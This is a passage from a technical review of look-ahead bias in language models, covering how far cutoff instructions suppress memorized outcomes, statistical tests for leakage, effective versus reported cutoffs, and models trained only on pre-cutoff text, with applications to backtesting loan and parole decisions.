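Comparing two models with different cutoffs avoids this problem. The answers to some questions became known in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain a difference between them.

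| Model | Cutoff | Brier score, last quarter of 2024 | Brier score, after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek did much better than GPT-5.1 on the questions whose answers it could have learned in training, and slightly worse on those whose answers neither model could have learned. Each model's scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. This is good evidence of recall, although it comes from only two models. The 48% figure is less certain, because some of the remaining gap may reflect how far ahead the models had to forecast.

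### Wording and placement

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested cutoff instructions on four kinds of task: predicting a large technology company's share price a year ahead, giving the date of an unpredictable event such as the *Costa Concordia* shipwreck, listing facts about a topic, and listing notable research papers. The study counted a share-price forecast within 3% of the true price as a leak, and included a price or event date only if the model could recall it without a cutoff instruction.

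The table shows leakage rates for two prompts. The first only asked the model to suppose it was a certain date. The second also told it not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Event date, cutoff a week before | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Event date, cutoff a year before | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
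| Facts about a topic | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o did better at avoiding the true share price, but partly by giving absurd forecasts. Its forecasts differed from those of human analysts by $72 on average without the instruction and by $491 with it. The high rates for research papers may not come entirely from a failure to suppress knowledge. A model asked to list the year's notable papers as if it were July 2014 has to know the month in which each one appeared, and Crane and colleagues' results suggest that models are often vague about such dates.

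Asking the model to check its own answer and redo it if necessary worked better in several cases. It cut Gemini's leakage on event dates from 97% to 20% when the cutoff was a week before the event. It did not help with facts about a topic.

Ding and colleagues compared ways of stating the same cutoff. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both instructions worked better before the question than after it. They conclude that models respond to surface wording and have no stable grasp of a cutoff. The placement result supports this, since the words were identical. The wording result is weaker evidence, because "assume today is" doesn't forbid using later knowledge.

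Having the model restate the rule also helps. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff at or before the year of each event. The model correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with an ordinary cutoff instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated its cutoff in a sentence and then recalled a relevant fact with its year. But "no" was always the correct answer, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have scored 100%.

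The questions in a harder test were about things that a later event had changed, but they didn't mention the event. GPT-4o chose the right answer 50.5% of the time with the ordinary instruction and 66.4% with the two extra steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered its accuracy to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later event.

### Models from 2026

Ding and colleagues gave the event-date task to three models from early 2026, averaging over the different wordings and placements.

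| Model | Leakage, cutoff 1 day before | Cutoff 14 days before | Cutoff 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

The one-day figures probably overstate the problem. A question about the date a ship ran aground implies that it did, and a model that guesses a date close to the one in the prompt will sometimes be right by chance. Gemini's 40.5% is harder to attribute to the question's wording or to chance.

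Memory still affects newer models' forecasts. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's answers to past forecasting questions with forecasts that two older models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's relative score dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff in December 2025. The largest such change at a date that was not a model's cutoff was 0.048. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports on HindsightBench, which shows, hides or changes the date on monthly economic data. The date triggered hindsight in all six 2026 models it tested.

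Later models may follow such instructions better. In Jhang's experiment, described in the section on hindsight, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models overcorrected slightly when told to set aside a known outcome. But that outcome was in the prompt, where the models could identify exactly what to ignore, whereas nothing marks a memory from training in this way.

Knowledge of later events does not always improve a model's forecast. In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a language model's reading of central-bank texts was one input to an estimate of current economic conditions. A probe detected knowledge of later events in the model, but this did not measurably improve accuracy. The paper also cites Glasserman and Lin's study of share trading, in which GPT's judgements of news headlines worked better with company names removed, even for periods covered by its training text. The model's associations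 with the companies seem to have interfered with its judgements more than knowledge of later events improved them.

### Ordinary borrowers, applicants and prisoners

These experiments used public facts, so extending their results to personal files is an inference. A model cannot recall a default that nobody wrote about, and most borrowers, job applicants and prisoners probably don't appear in its training text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled share prices from 2014 to September 2023 less accurately for smaller companies. Its average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth, where it was right only 49% of the time about whether the price had risen or fallen. A model that recalls so little about small listed companies is unlikely to recall one café owner's loan.

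Even a model that has never encountered particular loan applicants will have learned about the events around them. Suppose an analyst replays loan applications from January 2020. The model's training text covers the pandemic that closed restaurants two months later, so it may rate restaurant owners as riskier than nurses with the same finances. That would improve its results in the backtest but not help predict the next crisis. Crane and colleagues cite a study in which a model, asked to find risks in company statements from before the pandemic, sometimes mentioned Covid. Recessions and pandemics get as much coverage as elections, so a cutoff instruction may work as poorly for them as it did for Li and colleagues' political questions.

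An employer's name can have the same effect. In early 2022, two years at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could have looked impressive on a job application. A model trained on text about the company's collapse that November may rate the same applicant less favourably.

The training text also covers some individuals. A model trained on ProPublica's 2025 article about Louisiana's parole system may have learned how Alonzo Allen behaved after leaving prison, so it is poorly suited to evaluating the board's 2021 vote to release him. Researchers have also shared the COMPAS and Lending Club records for years, so a model may have trained on the same rows that an analyst uses to test it. A bank's private records are less likely to be in the training text.

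The bank can reduce its exposure by using the language model only for tasks whose answers don't depend on later events, such as copying an applicant's income from a letter. A separate scoring model, trained only on loans whose outcome windows had closed by the decision date, can estimate the risk.

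## Tests for later knowledge in a language model's answers

A bank that replays old decisions with a general-purpose language model can test whether the model's knowledge of later events affects its answers. Most such tests come from finance and economics, where outcomes are public and have exact dates. None can prove that a model's answers are unaffected by later knowledge, and several can give false positives, so each test's assumptions matter.

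### Events that nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for answers that no forecaster could have given at the time. They gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors, from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time of the call. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although nobody had coined the term when the calls took place. Without the instruction to use only that information, it appeared in 12.2%.

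The word "pandemic" is weaker evidence, because a careful analyst could have listed a pandemic as a risk in any year. Sarkar and Vafa therefore repeated the exercise with 1,000 calls from autumn 2018 and risks for 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% of the answers about 2020. When they also counted "supply chain", the figures were 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020, though the trade disputes of 2019 could explain some of that rise.

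They also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. A forecaster who doesn't know the results should be right about half the time in very close elections, but the model was right 70–80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. If anyone edited them after the vote, some of that accuracy could have come from the text instead of the model's memory.

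A test like this detects later knowledge only when it is visible in the answer. A model trained on text about the pandemic will pass if it writes only "weak demand for restaurant meals", so passing is weak evidence that the model didn't use later knowledge.

### Questions that contain only a name and a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory by taking away everything a forecast could be based on. Their prompt gives a company's name and a date, and asks whether its share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible word, and the researchers read off these probabilities to calculate what they call the lookahead propensity:

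L = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When asked about the shares' move that day, Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, L averaged 0.41 and peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. L stayed below 0.0001 in 2024, after the model's training text ended.

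A high L means only that the model gives a definite answer. To check whether the answers contained real memories, Gao and colleagues tested whether P(up) − P(down) predicted share returns. It did so only in the half of the sample with higher L.

A model can remember an outcome without using it, so they also tested whether memory affected the forecasts that the model made from news headlines. They assume that

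forecast = μ + γLε

where μ is the return that the headline justifies expecting, ε is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted, and γ is how far memory gets into the forecast. Nobody can observe γ directly, so they estimate

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × L + β₃ × (L × forecast) + error

If γ is zero, so is β₃. A positive β₃ means the forecasts work better where the model remembers more. The model rated each headline as bad, neutral or good news. A rating one step higher went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 points higher when L was 1.

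This result could also arise without recall, because headlines may be easier to interpret on days with heavy coverage, which are also the days a model recalls best. Gao and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the test on 2024, where β₃ was not significant. But L barely varied in 2024, so the regression could hardly have detected an effect. When they predicted companies' capital spending from earnings calls, tiny differences in the recall answers still predicted spending after the cutoff, when the model had nothing to recall. L may therefore partly reflect something else about a company, such as how well known it is.

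The test can also miss a complete leak. Suppose γ is 1 and L is always either 0 or 1. The model then gives a forecast free of later knowledge when it has not memorized the return, and the exact return when it has. In both cases, a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher, so β₃ is zero.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

A simpler test compares a model's results before and after its training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Profit Mirage* with five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. The agents traded large technology-heavy US stocks in the middle of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by about 13.8% in one period and 13.4% in the other, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower in the later period.

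Two periods with equal market returns can still differ in how easy they are to trade, and two half-years are a small sample. The agents' developers may also have tuned them on earlier markets, which would cause a drop even in a system with no language model. An experiment in the same paper avoids these problems by adding the knowledge deliberately. The researchers trained two small models further on share data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022 rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

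In another test, the agents received altered evidence, for example with an earnings report removed or prices replaced by random ones. They kept between 69% and 82% of their original predictions. Agents that remembered the actual outcomes would do this, but so would agents that always predicted a rise.

A comparison across the cutoff can also miss look-ahead. In the headline study by Gao and colleagues, a rating one step higher went with a return 0.21 points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher after it. Anyone who looked only for a drop would have concluded that memory played no part, although β₃ was positive in the earlier data. The figure may have been higher after the cutoff because headlines were more informative in 2024.

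### Why reported and effective cutoffs differ

These comparisons also need the right date, because a model's effective cutoff, after which its answers show no knowledge of events, can differ from the knowledge cutoff its maker reports. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimated effective cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and using an algorithm to find the dates at which each model's average score fell.

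| Model | Reported cutoff | Model's own answer when asked | Dates at which scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

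Asking a model for its cutoff date is clearly a bad method, because the reported date can be too late or too early. gpt-oss-120b had much less knowledge of the last ten months before its reported cutoff, while GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently had some knowledge of the seven months after its reported cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two falls in one model may correspond to separate stages of training. That may be right for some models, but twelve models from nine companies had their first fall in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine companies ended a training stage that month. A change in the questions, or in the web text they all used, would explain the shared date more easily. Refusals also complicate the results, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training text covered them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions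 about events after December 2024.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" in a slightly different sense. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia pages and found the version whose text each model predicted best. The RedPajama model had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best predicted versions from the middle of 2019. Searching its training data showed two reasons:

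- A new crawl of the web collects many old pages. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023.
- Software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces, so old versions pile up.

Models trained on the Pile, a text collection, closely matched their reported date because the Pile's developers had included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (Ai2, 2025) adds that the researchers could verify their findings for Ai2's Olmo model because its training text is public, but not for closed models.

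A model with an old effective cutoff in this sense may give outdated answers to someone who needs current tax rules. But its training data may still include later information that would bias a backtest, as RedPajama's included pages from 2023. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the limit. They note that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff, and that the stated date may not cover users' ratings of answers, which companies collect later and also train on.

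### HindsightBench

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, combined several of these ideas in one set of tests and applied it to 15 models from seven companies. A model receives US economic data for one month, as published at the time, and writes eight short trading hypotheses, each with a direction. The data cover 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. Each month comes in four versions:

| Version | What the model receives |
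|---|---|
| Dated | The data, the date, and background details that hint at the period |
| Date only | The data and the date |
| Masked | The data alone |
| Wrong date | The data with a date 66 months away from the true one |

For each version, Jia calculates the share of bearish hypotheses in 11 crisis months (from 2008–09, 2020 and 2022) and subtracts the share in 36 calm months. The table of measures below lists this difference as the gap.

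| Measure | How Jia calculates it | Left out when |
|---|---|---|
| Date effect | Gap with date only, minus gap when masked | The two versions lack usable answers for the same months |
| Wrong-date effect | Gap with months grouped by false date, minus gap with months grouped by true date | Same |
| Placebo | Bearish share with date only, minus share when masked, in months after the cutoff | (Recalculated if the model still remembers some of those months) |
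| Date recovery | Share of masked months for which the model names the right year | Fewer than ten usable answers |
| Effective cutoff | Last month for which the model claims to recall the market's direction in more than 10% of attempts | Its recalled directions are no better than chance |
| Recall and accuracy | Whether the link between recall and correct forecasts differs for bullish and bearish calls | Recall hardly varies |

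The main results follow, with effects in percentage points. The 95% intervals of both effects exclude zero for the first ten models and include zero for the others.

| Model | Generation | Date effect | Wrong-date effect | Effective cutoff | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
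| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 33.2 | 38.5 | February 2025 | None |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 | December 2024 | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 19.3 | 18.1 | November 2024 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 14.4 | 18.7 | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | 41.6 | 30.9 | July 2025 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 25.6 | 31.1 | June 2024 | January 2025 |
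| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16.7 | 24.2 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 | 1.6 | April 2024 | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 | 0.8 | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 5.6 | 7.6 | Not measurable | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | −9.6 | Not measurable | Not measurable | |

The date changed the hypotheses of all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect. When data from a calm month carried a date from a crisis, the affected models tended to produce bearish hypotheses.

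It is less clear whether this counts as look-ahead. By October 2008 the crisis was common knowledge, so a model that gives more pessimistic judgements when given that date may be using only what people knew at the time. Jia accepts that the effect shows knowledge of the period and not necessarily recall of the outcome. Still, the model judges the same figures differently when the date changes, which is a serious problem for a bank replaying dated applications.

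Among the twelve models with a measurable cutoff, the date effect appeared in all those with an effective cutoff of May 2024 or later and in none of the others. Model size does not explain the pattern, since Llama 3.1 70B did not show the effect and a Qwen3.6 model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time did. The cause could be newer training text or newer training methods, which the study cannot separate.

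Even with the date masked, GPT-5.5 named the right year for 100% of the months through 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 96%, so the date effect probably understates how much these models know. Background details can matter more than the date. For GPT-5.4-mini, they added 19.4 points to a date effect of 14.4 points. A test with only dated and masked versions would have attributed all 33.8 points to the date.

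The effective cutoffs span 22 months. Of the seven models with a reported cutoff date, five had an effective cutoff three to eight months earlier. The months between the two dates may still be unsafe for a backtest. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* found that GPT-5.5's advantage on forecasting questions fell in December 2025, six months after the effective cutoff that Jia measured on market directions.

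The results also depend on how the model runs. The date effect for Qwen3.6-27B varied with the numerical precision of its stored weights, measuring 19.3 points at 8 bits per weight, 17.2 at 4 bits and 5.6 at 16 bits. The 16-bit effect is not distinguishable from zero. Most of the change came from the masked version, and Jia could not establish why. Kimi-K2.6 has a reasoning mode that users cannot turn off, and it reached its length limit before giving an answer for 256 of the 258 masked months.

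Testing one model is cheap, with the full set costing $19.30 for GPT-5.4-mini, $29.45 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least $115 for GPT-5.5. Jia's results give reason not to rely on β₃ alone. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini answered that they recalled almost every month before their cutoffs, so L stayed near 1 and a test that depends on its variation could not be run.

### Models that cannot know the answer

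A model can score better than chance on a recall question even if it has no memory of the answer. *Reading or Remembering?*, the study of US central-bank text, shows this with ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before the end of a particular year. The researchers gave each model the name of a quarter and asked whether the first published figure for that quarter's GDP growth was above 2%.

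| Model | AUC over 100 quarters, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using for each quarter a version trained only on earlier years | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT with text up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| Seven modern open models | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The 2011 version could have learned the answers to about half the questions, but it still scored 0.60 on the later quarters, whose answers it could not have known. A model can do this if it leans towards "above" for years in which growth happens to be high. A memory-free family reached 0.79 on a second set of questions, about whether the central bank had raised or lowered interest rates, so the researchers drew no conclusions from that set.

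The modern models should therefore be compared with memory-free models on the same questions. Six of the seven modern models beat ChronoGPT's memory-free answers even after correction for seven comparisons, which is good evidence that they have memorized which years had strong growth. It is unclear whether they have memorized individual quarters, because few years contained enough quarters of both kinds.

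The study also examined membership tests, which try to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training text. A common one averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to the least expected 20% of the words, on the theory that a familiar document contains fewer surprises. The researchers checked this test on OLMo-2, whose training text is searchable. They found passages from central-bank documents up to 2 November 2022 and none from later ones, although the model's documentation gives a cutoff a year later. The membership score separated short policy statements from long minutes with an AUC of 0.83. Among documents of the same type and year, it separated those in the training text from the rest with an AUC of only 0.54. The score mostly reflected differences in the central bank's style over time and between document types.

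### Harmless memory or too small a sample?

Finally, the study tested whether memory of later events improved a forecast. Each model rated central-bank documents on five scales, such as the risk of inflation, and a statistical model combined the ratings with economic data to estimate GDP growth in the current quarter. There were 150 estimates, covering 50 quarters. Replacing the memory-free ratings with those of a model whose training data could cover some or all later events changed the typical error by amounts ranging from a 0.9% increase to a 3.4% decrease. None of these changes was statistically significant.

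One reading is that memory is harmless here, because a model asked about the tone of a document may not use what it knows about the following year. In support of this, the models with the best recall did not gain the most, and the ChronoGPT version whose training data ends in 2011 gained 0.6% without knowing any of the outcomes.

But the comparison could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. If the smallest detectable improvement is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, detecting a gain of 3.4% would take at least (8.8/3.4)² ≈ 6.7 times as much data, or more than 80 years of quarterly data. The results also depended heavily on the pandemic years. Qwen2.5-14B's gain was 6.3% with 2020 excluded and −0.3% with 2021 excluded. The statistical model was also poorly suited to this test, since it predicted GDP no better than the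 average of past growth.

The small sample is the better explanation for the null result. The result rules out a large benefit from memory in this one use but is little evidence against smaller ones, and the headline study found an effect with 91,357 observations. A lender with 100,000 old loans may have far fewer independent cases, perhaps closer to the number of months than to the number of loans, because loans made just before the same recession tend to fail together.

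### A procedure for a lender or a parole agency

Nobody appears to have run these tests on loan or parole files. The following procedure is an inference from the results above.

1. Fix the system. Record the exact model version, its numerical precision and its reasoning settings, and turn off web search. If any of these changes, run the tests again.
2. Mark the safe period. Treat a case as unseen only if its outcome became known after the model's release. An effective cutoff measured on local unemployment or large bankruptcies can show where memory is strong, but it cannot show where memory ends.
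3. Ask for recall without the file. Give the model an employer, town or industry and a month, and ask whether layoffs rose or fell, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. A parole agency should do the same for any case that reached the newspapers.
4. Change the date. Take applications from just before a shock that nobody foresaw, and prepare Jia's four versions of each. Using the months before a crisis, instead of the crisis itself, avoids counting knowledge that people already had.
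5. Put the same questions and files to a memory-free model. Count only the difference between the two models as evidence of memory.
6. Compare accuracy before and after the release date. Work out beforehand how small a difference the data could reveal, treating all the loans from one month as a group.

For step 4, suppose the applications are from January 2020 and the false date is January 2017. With invented figures, the model's average estimates of default risk might be:

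| Applicants with similar finances | Dated January 2017 | Dated January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant owners | 12% | 17% |
| Nurses | 9% | 10% |

The later date adds 5 points for restaurant owners and 1 point for nurses. This 4-point difference suggests that the model has information about the restaurant closures that began in March 2020. If a memory-free model shows the same difference, the reason is probably something lenders could already have known in January.

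A clear effect in steps 3 to 5 is enough reason to limit the backtest to the safe period. If the tests find no effect, the lender should publish the backtest's results with the smallest effect the tests could have detected, because a smaller leak could still exist.

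## Language models trained only on text from before a date

A point-in-time model is a language model trained only on text from before a fixed date. It cannot recall outcomes that were not in its training text, so it needs no instruction to ignore the future. It passes Fonseca's comparison of two worlds if the cutoff holds. The ChronoGPT models, used as a baseline in the previous section, are one example. Such a model could also replay the decision if it understands text well enough.

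### How to build one

Building such a model starts with dating its training text. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) dates each web page by the day Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected it. A page collected in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s, but it cannot contain anything from 2016. The crawl date is a safe availability time because the page was public in that exact wording on that day.

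One common way to train these models is to start from scratch for each cutoff date. Yan and colleagues trained twelve separate DatedGPT models this way, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 2,000 hours on one graphics chip. The other common way is to train one model on text in date order and save copies along the way. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained the first ChronoGPT on text up to 1999, then continued training it one year at a time up to 2024, saving a copy after each year. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) also trained on web text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year. Their run took about 28,000 chip-hours on newer chips and produced a model three times the size of DatedGPT.

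A chain of models, each made by training the previous one further on later text, makes better use of the same computing power. But if a later model performs better, either the extra training or the later text could be the reason. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, separated the two by training old models for longer on text already in their training data. A less common design, *TiMoE* (2025), trains one model per period and answers a question about a given year by combining only the models for periods up to that year.

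The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, needs a cutoff too. Developers fit it to a body of text so that common words stay whole, and a tokenizer fitted to later text may reveal which words became common after the cutoff by keeping them whole. For *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) fitted a new tokenizer for each year from 2013 to 2025, using only scientific papers and patents up to that year. Brini noticed that a tokenizer can also split years unevenly, keeping 2008 and 2015 whole but cutting 2019 and 2024 in two, so he made every digit its own token.

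At this point the model can only continue a text. To make it answer requests, developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, most of which come from recent people or recent models. The three families handle this differently:

- ChronoGPT. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, kept about 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 judged, with full confidence, to need no knowledge from after 1999. Every version trains on the same set.
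- The models of Kelly and colleagues. GPT-5 nano removed examples containing facts that could go out of date.
- DatedGPT. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 60,000 new question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's web pages. A script rejected any pair with a word that was neither on the page nor in a list of words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

### Where later knowledge can still get in

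A document's date can be accurate without being the date it became public. SciTBERT dates a patent application by the year of filing, but the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months later. The 2018 model therefore includes applications from November 2018 that the public could not read until 2020. Gebhart and Funk say that each model rests on an assumption of immediate access to its sources. That assumption may be fine for a history of science, but it would introduce look-ahead into a backtest of investments in new technology.

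If a developer downloads a document long after its stated date, the text may include edits made after the training cutoff. Brini's transcripts of company earnings calls come from a provider that revises them for weeks after the call. At the 2010 cutoff, 6.68% of the calls available for training were in a version that could postdate the cutoff, compared with at most 1.39% at later cutoffs. This is probably harmless for transcripts, since every version records the same conversation, but a news article with a correction added years later would be a bigger problem.

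Scanned print can carry a completely wrong date, as He and colleagues acknowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of Chinese text from before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which led to the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, being mistaken for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports that a Polish collection meant to end in 1918 included a translation of Proust from the late 1930s, because the library's catalogue classified the original work rather than the translation.

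The filters on instruction examples also have gaps. Kelly and colleagues' filter checks whether a fact could become outdated, not whether anyone knew it by the cutoff. Its instructions include "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example of a sentence to keep, but that version of the programming tool came out in 2022. A model with a 2013 cutoff could learn from such examples which tools programmers would later use. That would be a problem if an employer used the model to replay hiring decisions from 2014.

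DatedGPT's word check would catch React 18 on a page from 2013, but DeepSeek still chooses what to ask about, and its choice can reflect later events. If a page from 2013 lists ten small companies and DeepSeek asks about the one that later became famous, every word of the question passes the check. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Three families and their unrestricted rivals

Kelly and colleagues call their larger model PIT-4B. The table uses the scores they report to compare the 2024 version of each family with models trained without a date limit. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. The last column averages these two tests with the two others for which all six models have scores.

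| Model | Parameters | Training text | Yearly cutoffs | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | About 70 billion tokens of web pages, news and science | 1999–2024 | 43.9 | 52.5 | 48.1 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens of educational web pages per model | 2013–2024 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens of web pages | 2013–2024 | 72.2 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
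| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | No date limit | None | 62.0 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | No date limit | None | 76.0 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | No date limit | None | 76.0 | 72.1 | 68.0 |

(ChronoGPT had only 124 million parameters in the March 2025 draft of its paper.)

Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding look-ahead reduces performance "very little". That is about right for HellaSwag, but on science questions PIT-4B scores 27 points below the Gemma model of the same size and 18 points below one a quarter of its size.

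These models probably perform worse than large companies' models mainly because of the amount and quality of their training, not the date limit. DatedGPT's instruction-tuned version with a 2013 cutoff averaged 39.4 on seven tests, and the 2024 version, trained on the same amount of text, averaged 41.8. Eleven more years of knowledge therefore made little difference. University groups cannot match what large companies spend on training.

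The models that banks and employers could buy in late 2026 are much more capable than the date-restricted ones. They correctly answer most questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and can work for hours on a software project. In Yan and colleagues' tests, all three restricted families scored between 23% and 25% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. DatedGPT's 2024 version fully followed simple, checkable instructions, such as a length limit, in only 35% of prompts.

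### Checking the cutoff with perplexity

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. News from after the cutoff contains unfamiliar names and events, so perplexity should start to rise there. Some texts are harder to predict for any model, which is why researchers look at relative figures instead of raw ones.

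Yan and colleagues measured the relative perplexity of their 2020 model on company headlines from each quarter of 2013 to 2024. The perplexity changed direction around 2020 and then rose steadily, and the other versions showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that most of the training text for each version ends at the intended cutoff.

A model's greater surprise at later events is only weak evidence that no later text slipped into its training data. Liu measured his model's surprise at accounts of historical events, relative to a modern model's, and found it 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But the rise was gradual, beginning after the 1770s and speeding up in the 1820s, just after the court chronicles in the training text end. The cleaned collection still contained at least four books that may date from after 1840, and 2,741 notes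 by a 1924 editor of a medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the model would have revealed them. He found them by searching the training text for names and dates that his cleaning rules had not used, since searching for the same ones again would only have confirmed that the rules had run.

Asking a model about events after its cutoff has a similar weakness. No instruction-tuned version of ChronoGPT correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. But the version trained on text up to 2016 completed a list of presidents with George W. Bush for the 2008 election and Martin Luther King for 2016. If a model gets presidents wrong even when its training data covers them, this test could easily miss a few pages of later text in that data.

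### Does later knowledge help to predict returns?

Researchers can measure the value of later knowledge by replacing a point-in-time model with a later one from the same family. Yan and colleagues did this with 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. For each set, they asked both the version whose training text ended the year before the news and the 2024 version whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price.

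The table shows the increase in the next day's return, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), associated with a rating one standard deviation higher. The last column shows what Yan and colleagues call the lookahead premium.

| Model | Version from the year before | 2024 version | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 |
| PIT-4B, before instruction tuning | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
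| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 | Not significant |

The restriction cost little in this task, since an unrestricted Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 29.5. The premium needs more care. It comes from the equation

return = β₁ × earlier rating + β₂ × (later rating − earlier rating) + error

with controls for company and date, and Yan and colleagues read a positive β₂ as a sign of look-ahead. Rearranging gives

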